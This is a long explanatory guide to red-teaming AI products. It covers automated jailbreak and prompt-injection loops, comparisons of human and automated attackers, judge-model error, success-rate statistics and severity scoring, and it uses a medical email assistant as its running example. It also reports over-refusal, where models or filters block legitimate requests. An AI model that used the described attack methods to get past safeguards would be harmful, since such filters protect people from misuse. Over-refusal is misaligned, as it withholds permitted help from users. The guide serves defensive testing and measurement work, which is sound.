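The guide also warns people who test more dangerous things not to create illegal material to prove that a tool can produce it, and to keep their test content where nobody else can see it. Those who test a product without the developer's knowledge may lose their accounts. This can happen even to academic researchers. One person interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues said that OpenAI had cut off the lab's access after flagging its red-teaming study as a breach of the terms of use.

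### How an automated loop works

The focused attack is the easiest step to automate, because by then the team knows what it is looking for. The engineer's 200 runs needed only a simple script that sent prepared messages and checked whether the new dose appeared in the summary. An automated attack loop also uses the results of earlier attempts to write new ones.

The automated attack loop has an attacker (usually a language model), a target, and a judge that scores the target's output. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes four steps that most such attacks share: proposing attempts, scoring them, selecting the best, and updating the method for writing the next ones.

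For the dose test, the engineer might tell the attacker to write realistic clinic messages that the assistant will summarise wrongly. The first message raises a dose from 5 mg to 10 mg. The summary is correct, so the judge gives the attempt 1 out of 10. In the second attempt, the new dose comes in a separate reply. The summary mentions both doses without making clear which one applies, so the judge gives the attempt 5. The software keeps the second attempt and shows the attacker both scores. Next, the attacker puts an unrelated message between the prescription and the correction. The summary gives only the old dose, and the judge gives the attempt 9. The loop continues until it reaches its limit on attempts.

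This works because the judge can give a middle score. If it could answer only yes or no, it would mark both of the first two attempts as failures, and the attacker would have no reason to build on the second.

Loops differ mainly in how they update. A search method keeps a pool of attempts and has a model alter the best of them. Reinforcement learning updates the attacker model itself, making it more likely to write the kind of attempt that scored well. Gradient-based methods can also be used for the update, but Nasr and colleagues find them unreliable against language models and generally recommend methods that work on the text directly. They cite a well-known gradient method that takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to produce one short string.

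Any loop will optimize for a high score, whether or not the result is a real failure. Suppose the judge gives high marks to every summary that mentions two doses. The attacker will soon produce hundreds of messages that lead to good summaries, such as "increase from 5 mg to 10 mg", and the team will think it has found a serious problem. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited the scoring.

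### What PyRIT automates and what it leaves to people

PyRIT is Microsoft's open-source toolkit for building tests like these. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, it contains sets of prompts, converters that rewrite a prompt in another form, ready-made attack strategies, and scorers that can grade images as well as text. One of the strategies is PAIR, the attack loop used in the instruction experiment. Microsoft's team reports that PyRIT shifted the team from entirely manual probing to red teaming supported by automation.

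The email assistant's engineer could give PyRIT the pharmacist's 40 messages, have it produce Spanish versions, run each one many times and score the summaries against a written definition. This would save a lot of copying and pasting. But to connect PyRIT to the product, the engineer would have to write code that delivers each email to a test mailbox and collects the summary. Connecting it directly to the underlying model and entering one message at a time would be quicker, but the test would probably miss the old-dose failure, which depends on how the assistant handles separate replies.

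Microsoft's team says automated tools shouldn't take people out of red teaming. People should still decide which risks come first, how to attack a whole system and whether something is a new kind of harm. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) also argues for keeping people involved, but for a different reason. Red teaming has no standard definition of success, so software can't supply one, and people have to keep judging whether the methods are any good.

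PyRIT is a toolkit that can run both well-designed and poorly designed tests, so none of this is an argument against using it. In the dose campaign, the engineer had something worth automating after a customer noticed the superseded dose and a pharmacist knew that it was dangerous.

### People and software against the same targets

The security company Dreadnode runs Crucible, a website where people try to trick language models into, for example, revealing a hidden string of text. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 Crucible challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. Users solved 69.5% of the challenges on which they used some automation, and 47.6% of those they worked on only by hand.

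The gap is large, but nobody assigned the users to a method. People who can write attack software are probably more skilled and persistent to begin with. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with eight in manual ones. In one automated session, the software failed 613 times before it got a chatbot to reveal a hidden table, and few people would have kept going that long by hand. Users also had less reason to automate a challenge they could solve in five minutes, so they tended to use software on harder ones, which would make it look less effective. The researchers had to infer from timing and content which sessions were automated, and they admit they probably mislabelled some manual sessions.

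The "automated" group also includes everyone who mixed the two methods on the same challenge, which was more than half of it. The mixed efforts succeeded 63.1% of the time and the purely automated ones 76.9%. Mulla and colleagues nevertheless recommend that people supply the ideas and software try the variations. That may well be good advice, but these rates don't show it. (Some users presumably turned to software only after failing by hand, which would drag the mixed figure down.)

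Their finding that successful manual work was faster is even harder to interpret. They report that it was 5.2 times faster, but their medians, 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 with automation, differ by a factor of nearly eight. Whichever figure is right, the gap exists mostly because people solve easy challenges by hand.

Nasr and colleagues had people and software attack published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. More than 500 people took part in an online competition. On a selected group of scenarios and defences, the search software succeeded 69% of the time, and the people collectively succeeded every time, despite having limited information about the system and limited feedback from it. A defence counted as broken if any one participant broke it, so a company with five testers shouldn't expect a success rate close to 100%. The result does show that people could find attacks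 in 2025 that the software missed.

A year later, an automated system did much better. In November 2026 Anthropic announced Anvil, which runs many independent copies of its model Claude in parallel. Each copy messages the protected model, adjusts its approach based on the replies and tries again. Researchers can suggest some starting strategies. Chawin Sitawarin, who worked on Anvil, had built the search attack that lost to the crowd in 2025. A Chinese news report on the announcement, 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), gives results for three kinds of test.

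| Test | Human testers | Anvil |
|---|---|---|
| Eight questions about dangerous biology, against three generations of filters | Less severe jailbreaks than Anvil's in 23 of 24 combinations, equal in one | More severe jailbreaks in 23 of 24, equal in one |
| Six hacking tasks on four versions of the protected models | Tried 22 of 24 combinations and reported success in 11 | Succeeded in all 24 |
| Getting a model to reveal its hidden reasoning | First substantial leak after about 102,200 requests | First substantial leak after 435 requests |

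The biology result is the most convincing, because people and Anvil worked on the same questions and Anvil did far better. In a contest that rewarded jailbreaks, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for only one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three more. Within 24 to 48 hours, Anvil could find jailbreaks that gave significant harmful information.

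The hacking result depends on Anthropic's rule that the protected model had to perform every step. Anthropic did not count nine of the experts' 11 reported successes, because the experts had used a second, less protected model to write or run some of the code. The rule is a fair way to test a filter, but a criminal would be willing to use a second model, so the experts did better than two out of 22 if success is judged by real damage.

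For the hidden reasoning, the ratio of 235 to one compares only each side's first success, and the timing of that depends a lot on luck. The wider results still favour Anvil. By the time it had sent as many requests as the experts needed for their first leak, it had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks. The worst leaks each side found were about equally serious.

Access to the filters' scores may explain some of the difference. 智东西 reports that Anthropic's previous automated system lacked tools for probing these scores, which implies that Anvil has them. If the human testers saw only whether the filter had blocked them, they lacked the intermediate scores that make a loop effective. Anthropic was also testing its own product with its own system, and published the comparison itself. Even so, the claim that human experts are generally better at breaking a model's defences was reasonable in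 2025 but no longer holds for this kind of task.

People still found strategies that Anvil didn't. Anthropic took samples of attacks by people and by Anvil and had Claude sort them into 54 strategies. Both had used 30 of these, only people had used 18, and only Anvil had used six. Anvil's six were stronger, with a median score of 0.65 compared with 0.38 for the 18, and Anvil also did better on 21 of the 30 shared strategies. However, a team that relied on Anvil alone would have missed more than a third of the strategies that people tried. Anvil may have used some of those 18 in attacks that weren't sampled.

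In all these comparisons, somebody had decided beforehand what counted as success, whether a hidden string, an unauthorised action or an answer to one of eight questions. The results therefore show how well people and software search for a known kind of failure, but not which would first notice that the assistant keeps an old dose, or recognise that this matters.

### What automation now does well

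Once a team can define a failure, software can search for it more persistently than people can. In the hacking tests, more than 84% of Anvil's sessions included at least five attempts in a row to find wording that would just get past the filter. Results also depend heavily on the quality of the software. Anvil succeeded on 118 of 124 hacking tasks, while Anthropic's previous system succeeded on 75 with a similar budget. A team that found an automated tool useless in 2024 should try a newer one before giving up on automation.

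Software can also measure how much extra work a defence creates for an attacker. Anvil needed 100 to 1,000 messages for most hacking tasks with the filters off and 1,000 to 10,000 with them on, an increase of up to 28-fold. This is more useful to the blue team than knowing only that the filter can be broken, since a defence that multiplies an attacker's work by 28 may be well worth having.

Automated tools are also good for comparing versions of a filter. People learn from each round, so a tester who gets through a new filter faster may just have improved, whereas software can start every round from the same point. Anthropic built a library of 79 test sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before, and used it to compare successive filters for hidden reasoning. This cut an evaluation from about a day to three hours and still ranked the filters in the same order of strength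 as the longer evaluation had. With an early filter on the model Opus 5.5, Anvil needed 2,631 requests before half its sessions produced a substantial leak, compared with 9,003 with the current filter.

The success rate for extracting hidden reasoning from the models in real use fell over the same period, from 18.6% to 8.1% for Opus 5 and from 33.8% to zero for Fable 5.1. Anthropic made other improvements at the same time and doesn't credit the whole fall to Anvil. Still, the figures suggest that filters that were harder for the software to beat were also harder for real attackers to beat.

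Most companies can't do all this with an ordinary customer account. The attacker needs to be a strong model, and strong models have their own safeguards. When Anthropic left these on in the model that Anvil used to attack, they blocked up to 97% of sessions, 85% of them at the first request. A team without special access may have to use a weaker model with public weights, which will probably produce weaker attacks.

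The dose test doesn't have this problem, because any model will write a message from an imaginary clinic. The company could run the engineer's 200 messages every night and see by morning whether an update had brought back the old-dose failure.

### How people build and reuse prompt sets

Many automated tests start from a set of attack prompts. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people, 12 of whom had made their own set. They usually took harm categories from a published list and wrote prompts to fit, sometimes with a language model's help. One used a model for wide coverage and people for subtler prompts. Four collected real or staged conversations between people and models, and one of these four organised sessions in Spanish and Basque.

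The other ten reused existing sets, some because few were available when they began. Others wanted to compare their method with earlier ones, which is difficult unless both use the same prompts. That is a good reason in research, but a product team that wants to know whether patients will get the right dose doesn't need to compare its results with those of a 2023 paper.

A team that reuses a prompt set also adopts its creators' idea of harm. One interviewee chose mostly prompts about illegal acts because fake news about celebrities seemed less serious. Another removed 100 copyright prompts from a well-known set because its labels didn't match his understanding of the law. But most people who reused a set seldom questioned its categories, and some considered their own data varied because it had examples from every category.

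Building a set from scratch doesn't remove the problem. A researcher who collected prompts about stigmas kept those that seemed reasonable to his own team and to people living in the United States. The person who ran the Spanish and Basque sessions fixed 22 categories in advance, while another researcher sorted what chatbot users had done into six. Sorting real conversations afterwards can reveal harms that nobody had listed, but the grouping then depends on one researcher's judgment.

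The sets tend to lack the setting in which someone would use the answer, the earlier parts of a conversation, and any particular user. This is partly because of how the researchers see the task. If the goal of red teaming is to find as many successful prompts as possible, short prompts with no particular user are ideal because they are easy to run and count. The field also rewards new techniques, and one interviewee said that rewriting prompts contributes little technologically. None of the 22 interviewees had worked with an expert from outside computer science on red teaming, so nobody involved was likely to ask about the patient.

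The missing details, such as the language of the prompt, can change the result. One interviewee asked a model in English and in Chinese whether using a phone for a long time would affect their eyesight. The English answer was harsh and sarcastic and said damage was certain, while the Chinese answer told the user not to worry and to carry on. A test set with the question in only one language would have missed this difference.

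### Ways to waste a thousand attempts

The most wasteful mistake is to automate before anyone understands the failure. If the email assistant's team had started an automated loop on the first day with the goal of "medical errors", the judge would have flagged misspelled clinics and missing greetings along with the wrong doses, and the pharmacists would have spent their two days sorting them. One person interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues worked in a better order. He read a model's answers himself, worked out what the bad ones had in common, and only then wrote instructions for a judge model. A team is probably ready to automate when two people can read the same 20 answers and mostly agree on which are failures.

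Replaying old public prompts is cheaper but more misleading. The developer may have trained the model on them or built a filter around them, so a good score may show only that the product can handle those particular prompts. Nasr and colleagues tested two defences that make the user's instructions more prominent to the model. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but a search that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. For a third defence, which trained the model against known attacks, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Anthropic saw a similar but smaller effect. Its newest filter for hidden reasoning missed only 0.4% of a fixed set of attacks, yet Anvil could still get past it with about three times as many requests as before.

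Old prompts are still useful for checking that a repaired flaw stays repaired. To check anything beyond that, the team should withhold some tests from the people who make the repairs. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) did this when they had an AI agent improve the safety of a small model. They let the agent test its work on 338 questions any number of times, but did not use the other 337 until it had chosen its final version.

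Automated tools also tend to find the same problems repeatedly. OpenAI wrote in November 2024 that automated red teams often either repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. Downloaded sets are repetitive too. An interviewee who used BeaverTails, a popular set with more than 100 harmful actions, found that most were rewordings of the same action.

OpenAI's remedy was to train the attacking model with one reward for success and another for differing from its own past attempts. This helps, but the team has to decide what counts as different. A loop could write 1,000 clinic messages about 1,000 different drugs, all of which fail because the correction came in a separate reply. The wording varies, but the blue team has only one problem to fix. Somebody on the team could read 30 randomly chosen failures and sort them by cause, as in the fifth step of the campaign. If 29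 have the same cause, the team should block that route and let the software search for another.

Teams often test only single prompts because they are the easiest to automate. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite research by Singhania and colleagues in which certain models were 71% more vulnerable after a five-turn conversation in English. If a product can act, teams also need to check its actions, because the text may look fine while the action is wrong. For the hidden deadline, the test software has to check the mailbox as well as the summary.

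Longer conversations matter for the dose test too. The retired man reads in a correct summary that he should take one 10 mg tablet in place of his old 5 mg one. He still has some of the old tablets, so he asks whether he should take both. If the assistant says yes, he takes 15 mg, but a test that stopped at the summary would have recorded a pass.

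## Judging, counting and reporting what was found

A tester playing the retired man asks the email assistant whether to take both his old and his new tablets, and the assistant says yes. Both pharmacists consider the answer dangerous, so the team tells the blue team the same day. But one bad answer can't show whether the assistant would say this to one patient in two or one in ten thousand. A slide headed "Assistant tells patients to double up on tablets" would leave managers to guess, and most would guess too high. (All figures for the email assistant in this section are invented.)

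### From one bad answer to a rate

An engineer reruns the same conversation 50 times, each in a new session, and doesn't count the original run. The assistant says yes in six of the 50 runs, or 12%. Because 50 runs is a small sample, the usual 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 5% to 24%. The report should give that interval, or at least "six of 50", so that readers can calculate it.

Those runs test only one conversation, and patients will ask in other ways. So the engineer writes ten versions of the question and runs each 20 times. The assistant fails in 18 of the 200 runs, but 15 of those failures come from two versions, both of which call the old tablets "my usual ones". Runs of the same wording tend to come out alike, so these 200 runs provide less information than questions from 200 different patients would.

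*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a standard correction for this. The team divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per wording and ρ measures how alike the runs of one wording are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. In this case ρ is roughly 0.25, so the 200 runs provide about as much information as 35 independent ones. The correction is approximate, but it suggests that the team would learn more from ten new wordings than from another 200 runs of the old ones.

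Published figures can also be unclear about what they count. Kaur cites Anthropic's description of its model Claude 2. The company took five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported a harmful result for four prompts (1.2%). That is a rate per prompt, but users receive individual responses, and nobody outside the company can work out what share of the 1,640 responses was harmful.

Some of the variation comes from the judge. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, had judge models grade each jailbreak ten times and counted a success only if all ten verdicts were "harmful". Success rates were 12 to 24 percentage points lower than with a single verdict. The gap disappeared when the researchers turned off the judge's randomness, so the randomness must have caused it. They used only ten prompts, so the figures are rough.

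Turning off the randomness is easy and makes a judge consistent, though it may repeat the same mistake every time. Requiring ten out of ten is less useful to a product team. If the team applied that rule to the assistant's answers, the advice about the two tablets would almost never count as a flaw, because it appears in only 12% of runs, even though it could put someone in hospital.

### Attack success rates and the number of tries

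The engineer's 12% is a share of attempts. In research papers, an attack success rate is more often a share of goals, such as getting a model to explain how to build a phishing site. A goal may count as achieved if any one of several hundred attempts works. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparing these rates often fails to show which system is safer or which attack is stronger. They liken the problem to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

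One of their examples is a paper by Huang and colleagues, who reported that a new attack on Meta's Llama 2 succeeded for 89% of goals, compared with 31% for an established attack called GCG. For the new attack, Huang and colleagues collected eight responses under each of 49 settings and kept the one that looked most harmful, so the attack had 392 chances at each goal. GCG improved its prompt over 500 steps but then got only one response per goal.

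If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 1% and 392 tries, this is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%, as Chouldechova and colleagues report.

| Tries | Chance of at least one success at 1% per try | At 0.1% per try |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
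| 50 | 39.5% | 4.9% |
| 392 | 98.1% | 32.4% |

A model that refuses 99 times out of 100 can therefore look almost completely broken. This doesn't prove that GCG is the better attack. To compare the two, somebody could give each attack 392 tries, for instance by testing 392 of the prompts that GCG produces during its 500 steps.

In one of their own experiments, Chouldechova and colleagues gave a Llama 2 model 160 supposedly harmful requests from a study by Chu and colleagues, 50 times each, with no jailbreak and the model's randomness set high. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreaks that Chu and colleagues had tested on the model scored 88%, and most of the others scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but anyone who advertises a new jailbreak should first check that it works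 better than repeating the request without it.

The formula fails when some goals are much easier to achieve than others. Suppose attacks succeed on 1% of tries on average. If every goal has a 1% chance per try, attackers will achieve nearly all of them within 392 tries at each. But if one goal in 100 is achieved on every try and the other 99 never are, attackers will still have achieved only 1% of the goals after a million tries at each. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found that such differences can reverse the ranking of two attacks as the number of tries grows. On GPT-4.1 mini, the attack that did worse on the first try had overtaken the other by the fifteenth.

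Feng and colleagues offer a way to estimate what many tries would achieve without running them all. A team makes n tries at each goal, measures the share of goals achieved, and fits a number, α, that describes how the chance of success varies between goals. α is small when many goals almost never succeed. The predicted share after N tries is then 1 − (1 − share after n) × (n/N)^α. For example, if 60% of goals are achieved within 100 tries and α is 0.4, about 84% should be achieved within 1,000. In the researchers' tests, predictions from 100 tries were off by less than two percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

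Which rate a team needs depends on its threat model. The retired man asks once, so the single-try rate describes his risk. A scammer can send the same booby-trapped email to a million people or rewrite it every hour, so the team needs the rate over many tries to describe that risk. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends reporting both rates, along with how much the attempts differed and whether testing stopped at an early success.

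The definition of an attempt also affects the reported success rate, as it did in the earlier prompt injection contest. In a public contest in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and broke the models 157,308 times, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The success rate was 2.8% of attempts, though 26% of participants managed at least one break. Gray Swan counts every message as an attempt, so a conversation that succeeds on its tenth message adds ten attempts and one success. Counting conversations instead might have produced a much higher rate for the same events.

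### Different prompts and different judges

Two teams that allow the same number of tries may still be measuring different things, because one has asked for worse things than the other. The 160 requests from Chu and colleagues were supposed to break the rules of large AI companies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how the paid subscriptions of adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy. They judged that answering would clearly break it in one case and clearly not in two, with the other seven borderline. A model that answers such questions scores badly for being helpful. (As the experiment on instructions showed, what testers are told to look for also changes the rate.)

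The judge matters at least as much. Chouldechova and colleagues point to a jailbreak study in which a rule-based judge counted 24% of attacks as successful against Claude 3 Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT put the figures at 64% and 36%, which made Sonnet look like the safer model instead of Haiku.

Even a single judge can treat two models differently. On average, the measured rate equals

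TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is now the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks really succeed half the time against both of two models, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The measured rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%. This can happen if the judge recognises 76% of the successes against the first model and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless answers, while the figures for the second are 90% and 30%. Quoting the judge's overall accuracy would not have revealed the problem. A team that compares two products, or the same product before and after a repair, has to check the judge on each.

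### Why judge errors matter most when failures are rare

Suppose, for example, that the email assistant gives a wrong dose in 1% of summaries, and a judge model grades 10,000 of them. The judge recognises 90% of the wrong doses and wrongly flags 5% of the good summaries. That accuracy would be respectable for many tasks.

| | Before a repair | After a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with a wrong dose | 100 | 50 |
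| Wrong doses the judge flags | 90 | 45 |
| Good summaries the judge flags | 495 | about 498 |
| Measured failure rate | 5.9% | 5.4% |

The measured rate is nearly six times the true rate, and about 85% of the flagged summaries are fine. The repair halves the number of wrong doses, but the measured rate barely changes, so the blue team might conclude that the repair failed.

If the team knows how often the judge errs, it can rearrange the formula to find the true rate: (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR). Here that is (5.85 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 1%. But with failures this rare, the result depends heavily on the estimate of the FPR. If the team had estimated it at 4.5%, the result would be 1.6%, and an estimate of 6% would give a rate below zero. A better use of the pharmacists' time is to read the 585 flagged summaries and remove the false alarms, then read a random few hundred of the rest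 to see whether the judge is missing many failures.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judge models do little better than chance at grading the output of attacks. It tested four judges against human labels for 6,642 responses from four models under five kinds of attack. The result is real but narrower than the title suggests, because people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the plain refusals that are easy to grade. The four judges were also older and mostly small models.

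In one of the study's comparisons, an attack that makes many attempts and keeps the response the judge scores highest had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterward. Several judges could also agree almost unanimously and still be wrong, so adding judges is no substitute for human review. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses for each goal before counting that goal as achieved.

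### Scoring how serious a failure is

The team now knows roughly how often the assistant gives the bad advice about tablets and has to decide how much that matters. *CART* (2026) describes an automated red-teaming system that combines four ratings into a weighted average: severity, how far the damage would spread, how reliably the failure recurs, and how confident the judge is. The system then applies thresholds to that average to sort the findings from P0, the most urgent, to P3.

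Equal weights can rank a trivial fault above a serious one. Suppose the tablet advice gets 5 out of 5 for severity, 2 for spread, 2 for recurrence and 4.5 for confidence, an average of about 3.4. If the assistant misspells a clinic's name every time, that gets 1 for severity but 5 for everything else, an average of 4.0. *CART* lets each team choose its weights, and giving severity 70% of the total would put the tablet advice well ahead, at 4.35 to 2.2. Confidence doesn't belong in the sum, because a person should soon look at any possible catastrophe that the judge is unsure about. The team could record confidence separately and use it to decide what to check next.

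Judging misuse means looking at the request as well as the reply. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI, which sells this kind of testing, scores the two separately. Graders rate the request before they read the reply, because the same request looks more malicious when the reply is dangerous than when it is harmless. They then rate how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to supply. For example, a user given working code still needs a target, while a user given only an explanation must also write the code.

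The two scores together determine the severity, from P0 to P2. For example, a working software vulnerability scanner is a medium finding if the user asked to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a victim. Graders score the whole conversation, so they treat three harmless-looking pieces that combine into a working tool as a complete tool.

In September 2026, Oathout and colleagues at Scale gave six models 1,849 cyber misuse prompts, all written by people. A judge model counted a violation if the answer was attack-oriented and specific enough to act on. The highest violation rate was 44%, for a model with public weights. The leading closed models all stayed under 16%, and the best two under 1%. Judge error could not easily explain the gap between 44% and 1%, but it might explain the gap between the best two models, because a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer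 in 100 would report about 18 violations, or 1% of the prompts, by itself. Every prompt was a single message, but the researchers recommend testing models as coding agents that write and run code, because attackers use them that way.

### What the failure adds to what people already have

An alarming answer may make no difference to an attacker who could get the same help elsewhere. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful capability uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow, and argues that researchers should measure it in studies with people. Few red teams can run such a study for each finding, but they can at least answer the questions in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS: who is the actor, what does that person already have, which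 obstacle does the model remove, and what changes as a result in speed, scale or required expertise?

In June 2026, a report that lacked a comparison with other models had serious consequences. Amazon researchers reported a way round the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 that got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of the report and imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company found afterwards that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

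Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but anyone with the report and access to those models could repeat the test. The test also covers only the outputs in the report. A way round a safeguard might produce worse outputs that nobody has tried to get yet, so a team should compare the most harmful output it can get, as well as the first one it saw.

The comparison is central to a draft scale that Anthropic published that July for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The scale runs from 0 to 4 and adds up scores for how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily attackers could learn of it. If the first score is zero, the total is zero. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. The example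 assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have been serious then. Every scanner now detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak scores zero, and severity scores therefore need to be dated.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* calls the draft a reasonable start but objects that it ignores where the model is running. The same jailbreak is minor in a customer service chatbot and an emergency in an agent that controls a company's servers. The newsletter also doubts that outsiders will trust a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates. (Its author is a founding member of a competing project.) Both objections seem right. A red team testing a product can easily address the first because it knows what the product can reach.

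When a failure involves no attacker, the team should compare it with what the user would have had without the product. The retired man would have had the clinic's email, which was in small print but gave the right dose.

### Refusing a reasonable request is also a failure

Anthropic responded to the Amazon report with a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The company says the filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. That trade-off may be worthwhile, but judging it requires measuring both how many attacks the filter stops and how many harmless requests it blocks.

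Cybersecurity shows the problem clearly because defenders use the same tools and vocabulary as attackers. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which three leading models refused a request, then complied when the same request had a different introduction. The refusal would hardly have delayed an attacker, but it kept out honest people who didn't know the right introduction. Scale Labs, Scale's research arm, has used 2,390 real interactions from a college cyber defence competition to study how often models refuse authorised defenders.

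Scale's own scoring counts refusal of a legitimate request as a failure. Its testers write one topic in four ways and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. The email assistant's team could similarly include harmless requests in its tests. Suppose the blue team stops the bad advice by making the assistant decline every question about tablets. The failure rate would fall to zero, but the retired man could no longer find out when to take his. If the team also asks 50 harmless questions about medicine and the assistant refuses 46, the report should put the two results side by side, because averaging them would hide both.

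### What it means to find little or nothing

If a team reports 40 flaws in spring and 12 in autumn, the product may have become safer, or the autumn team may have had fewer testers, less time or harder targets. The spring team may also have counted 30 wordings of one flaw as 30 flaws. Once managers treat the count as a measure of safety, testers can make the product look safer by searching less thoroughly. Still, Chouldechova and colleagues stress that a list of flaws is valuable even without percentages.

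Finding no failures is easier to interpret, provided the team knows how many independent trials it ran. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no failures in 50 trials, the team can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 6%, and with none in 300, below about 1%.

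Kaur, who works at a security testing company's research lab, uses this long-established arithmetic to examine what benchmarks can show about rare harms. The last column is for 520 prompts, the same number as in AdvBench, a widely used prompt set.

| True failure rate | Prompts needed to keep the chance of a clean result below 5% | Chance that 520 prompts find nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.5% |
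| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 59.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 94.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 99.5% |

Existing benchmarks are big enough for fairly common failures, and Kaur criticises people who dismiss them altogether. But they are far too small for rare failures, which still add up at scale. At ten million summaries a day, a failure rate of one in 100,000 means 100 bad summaries.

Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a manager thinks a model is equally likely to fail at a certain rate or at half that rate. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, 520 clean prompts reduce the probability of the higher one from 50% to about 7%. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the probability falls only to 44%. For harms rarer than about one in 72,000, even 100,000 clean prompts would not halve the odds of the higher rate. Kaur concludes that asking for larger benchmarks is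 pointless in that range and that developers must rely on other kinds of evidence. Nobody knows whether help with biological weapons, for instance, is that rare, and Kaur doesn't claim that it is.

One of Kaur's results is that, when failures are common enough, seeing no failures is stronger evidence about the failure rate than seeing one. With 520 prompts, a model that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times, and one that fails 0.5% of the time should fail two or three times. A single failure therefore also points to the lower rate, but less strongly than no failures would. This reasoning applies only to the rate. If the failure is a working recipe for a nerve agent, one is enough to show that the model can produce it, even if the model refuses hundreds of other times.

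These bounds apply only to the kind of input tested. If the 300 clean summaries all came from short messages in English, they give no bound for long messages in Spanish. Kaur compared two popular sets of attack prompts with 9,089 real messages to chatbots and found them very different. This is expected because most people aren't attacking anything, and the comparison can't show how closely the sets resemble real attacks.

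The arithmetic also requires independent trials, and a skilled tester's messages aren't independent. Someone who sends 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last, has made one attempt at breaking the system. Kaur therefore treats the whole campaign as a single trial and asks how often it would succeed against a model that has the flaw and against one that doesn't. If those rates are 90% and 10%, one failed campaign cuts the odds that the flaw is there to a ninth of what they were. If they are 90% and 85%, it cuts the odds by only a third. These percentages are illustrative, and the success rate against a model without the flaw is hard to estimate in practice.

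The first is easier, because the team can test its testers. The email assistant's company could include an old version that still has the old-dose failure, without telling the testers, and see whether they find it. If they do, a week of finding no failures in the new version is encouraging. Otherwise, that week shows very little about whether the assistant is safe.

### Writing it down

Many findings reach developers without the details needed to fix the flaws. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 forms that companies and other organisations use to collect reports of AI flaws, and consulted 49 experts. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it (such as through a website or inside another company's product) and the location, which affects which laws apply. Most forms ask only for the model's name. Only two ask whether the finding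 is already public or soon will be, although recipients consider this critical for deciding what to handle first. The forms range from seven questions to 53, and a long one may put people off reporting. The form that Longpre and colleagues built has six compulsory questions and others that appear only when relevant.

An internal team can afford more detail than a stranger filling in a form. For the tablets, the report might contain the following.

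| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | The assistant tells a patient to take the old and new tablets together |
| System | Exact versions of the assistant and its model, reached through the web app with a test account in Britain |
| Settings | Hidden instructions in force that day, and the model's randomness setting |
| Steps | Both clinic emails, the summary and the question, word for word |
| Frequency | 6 of 50 reruns; 18 of 200 across ten wordings, 15 of them from two wordings |
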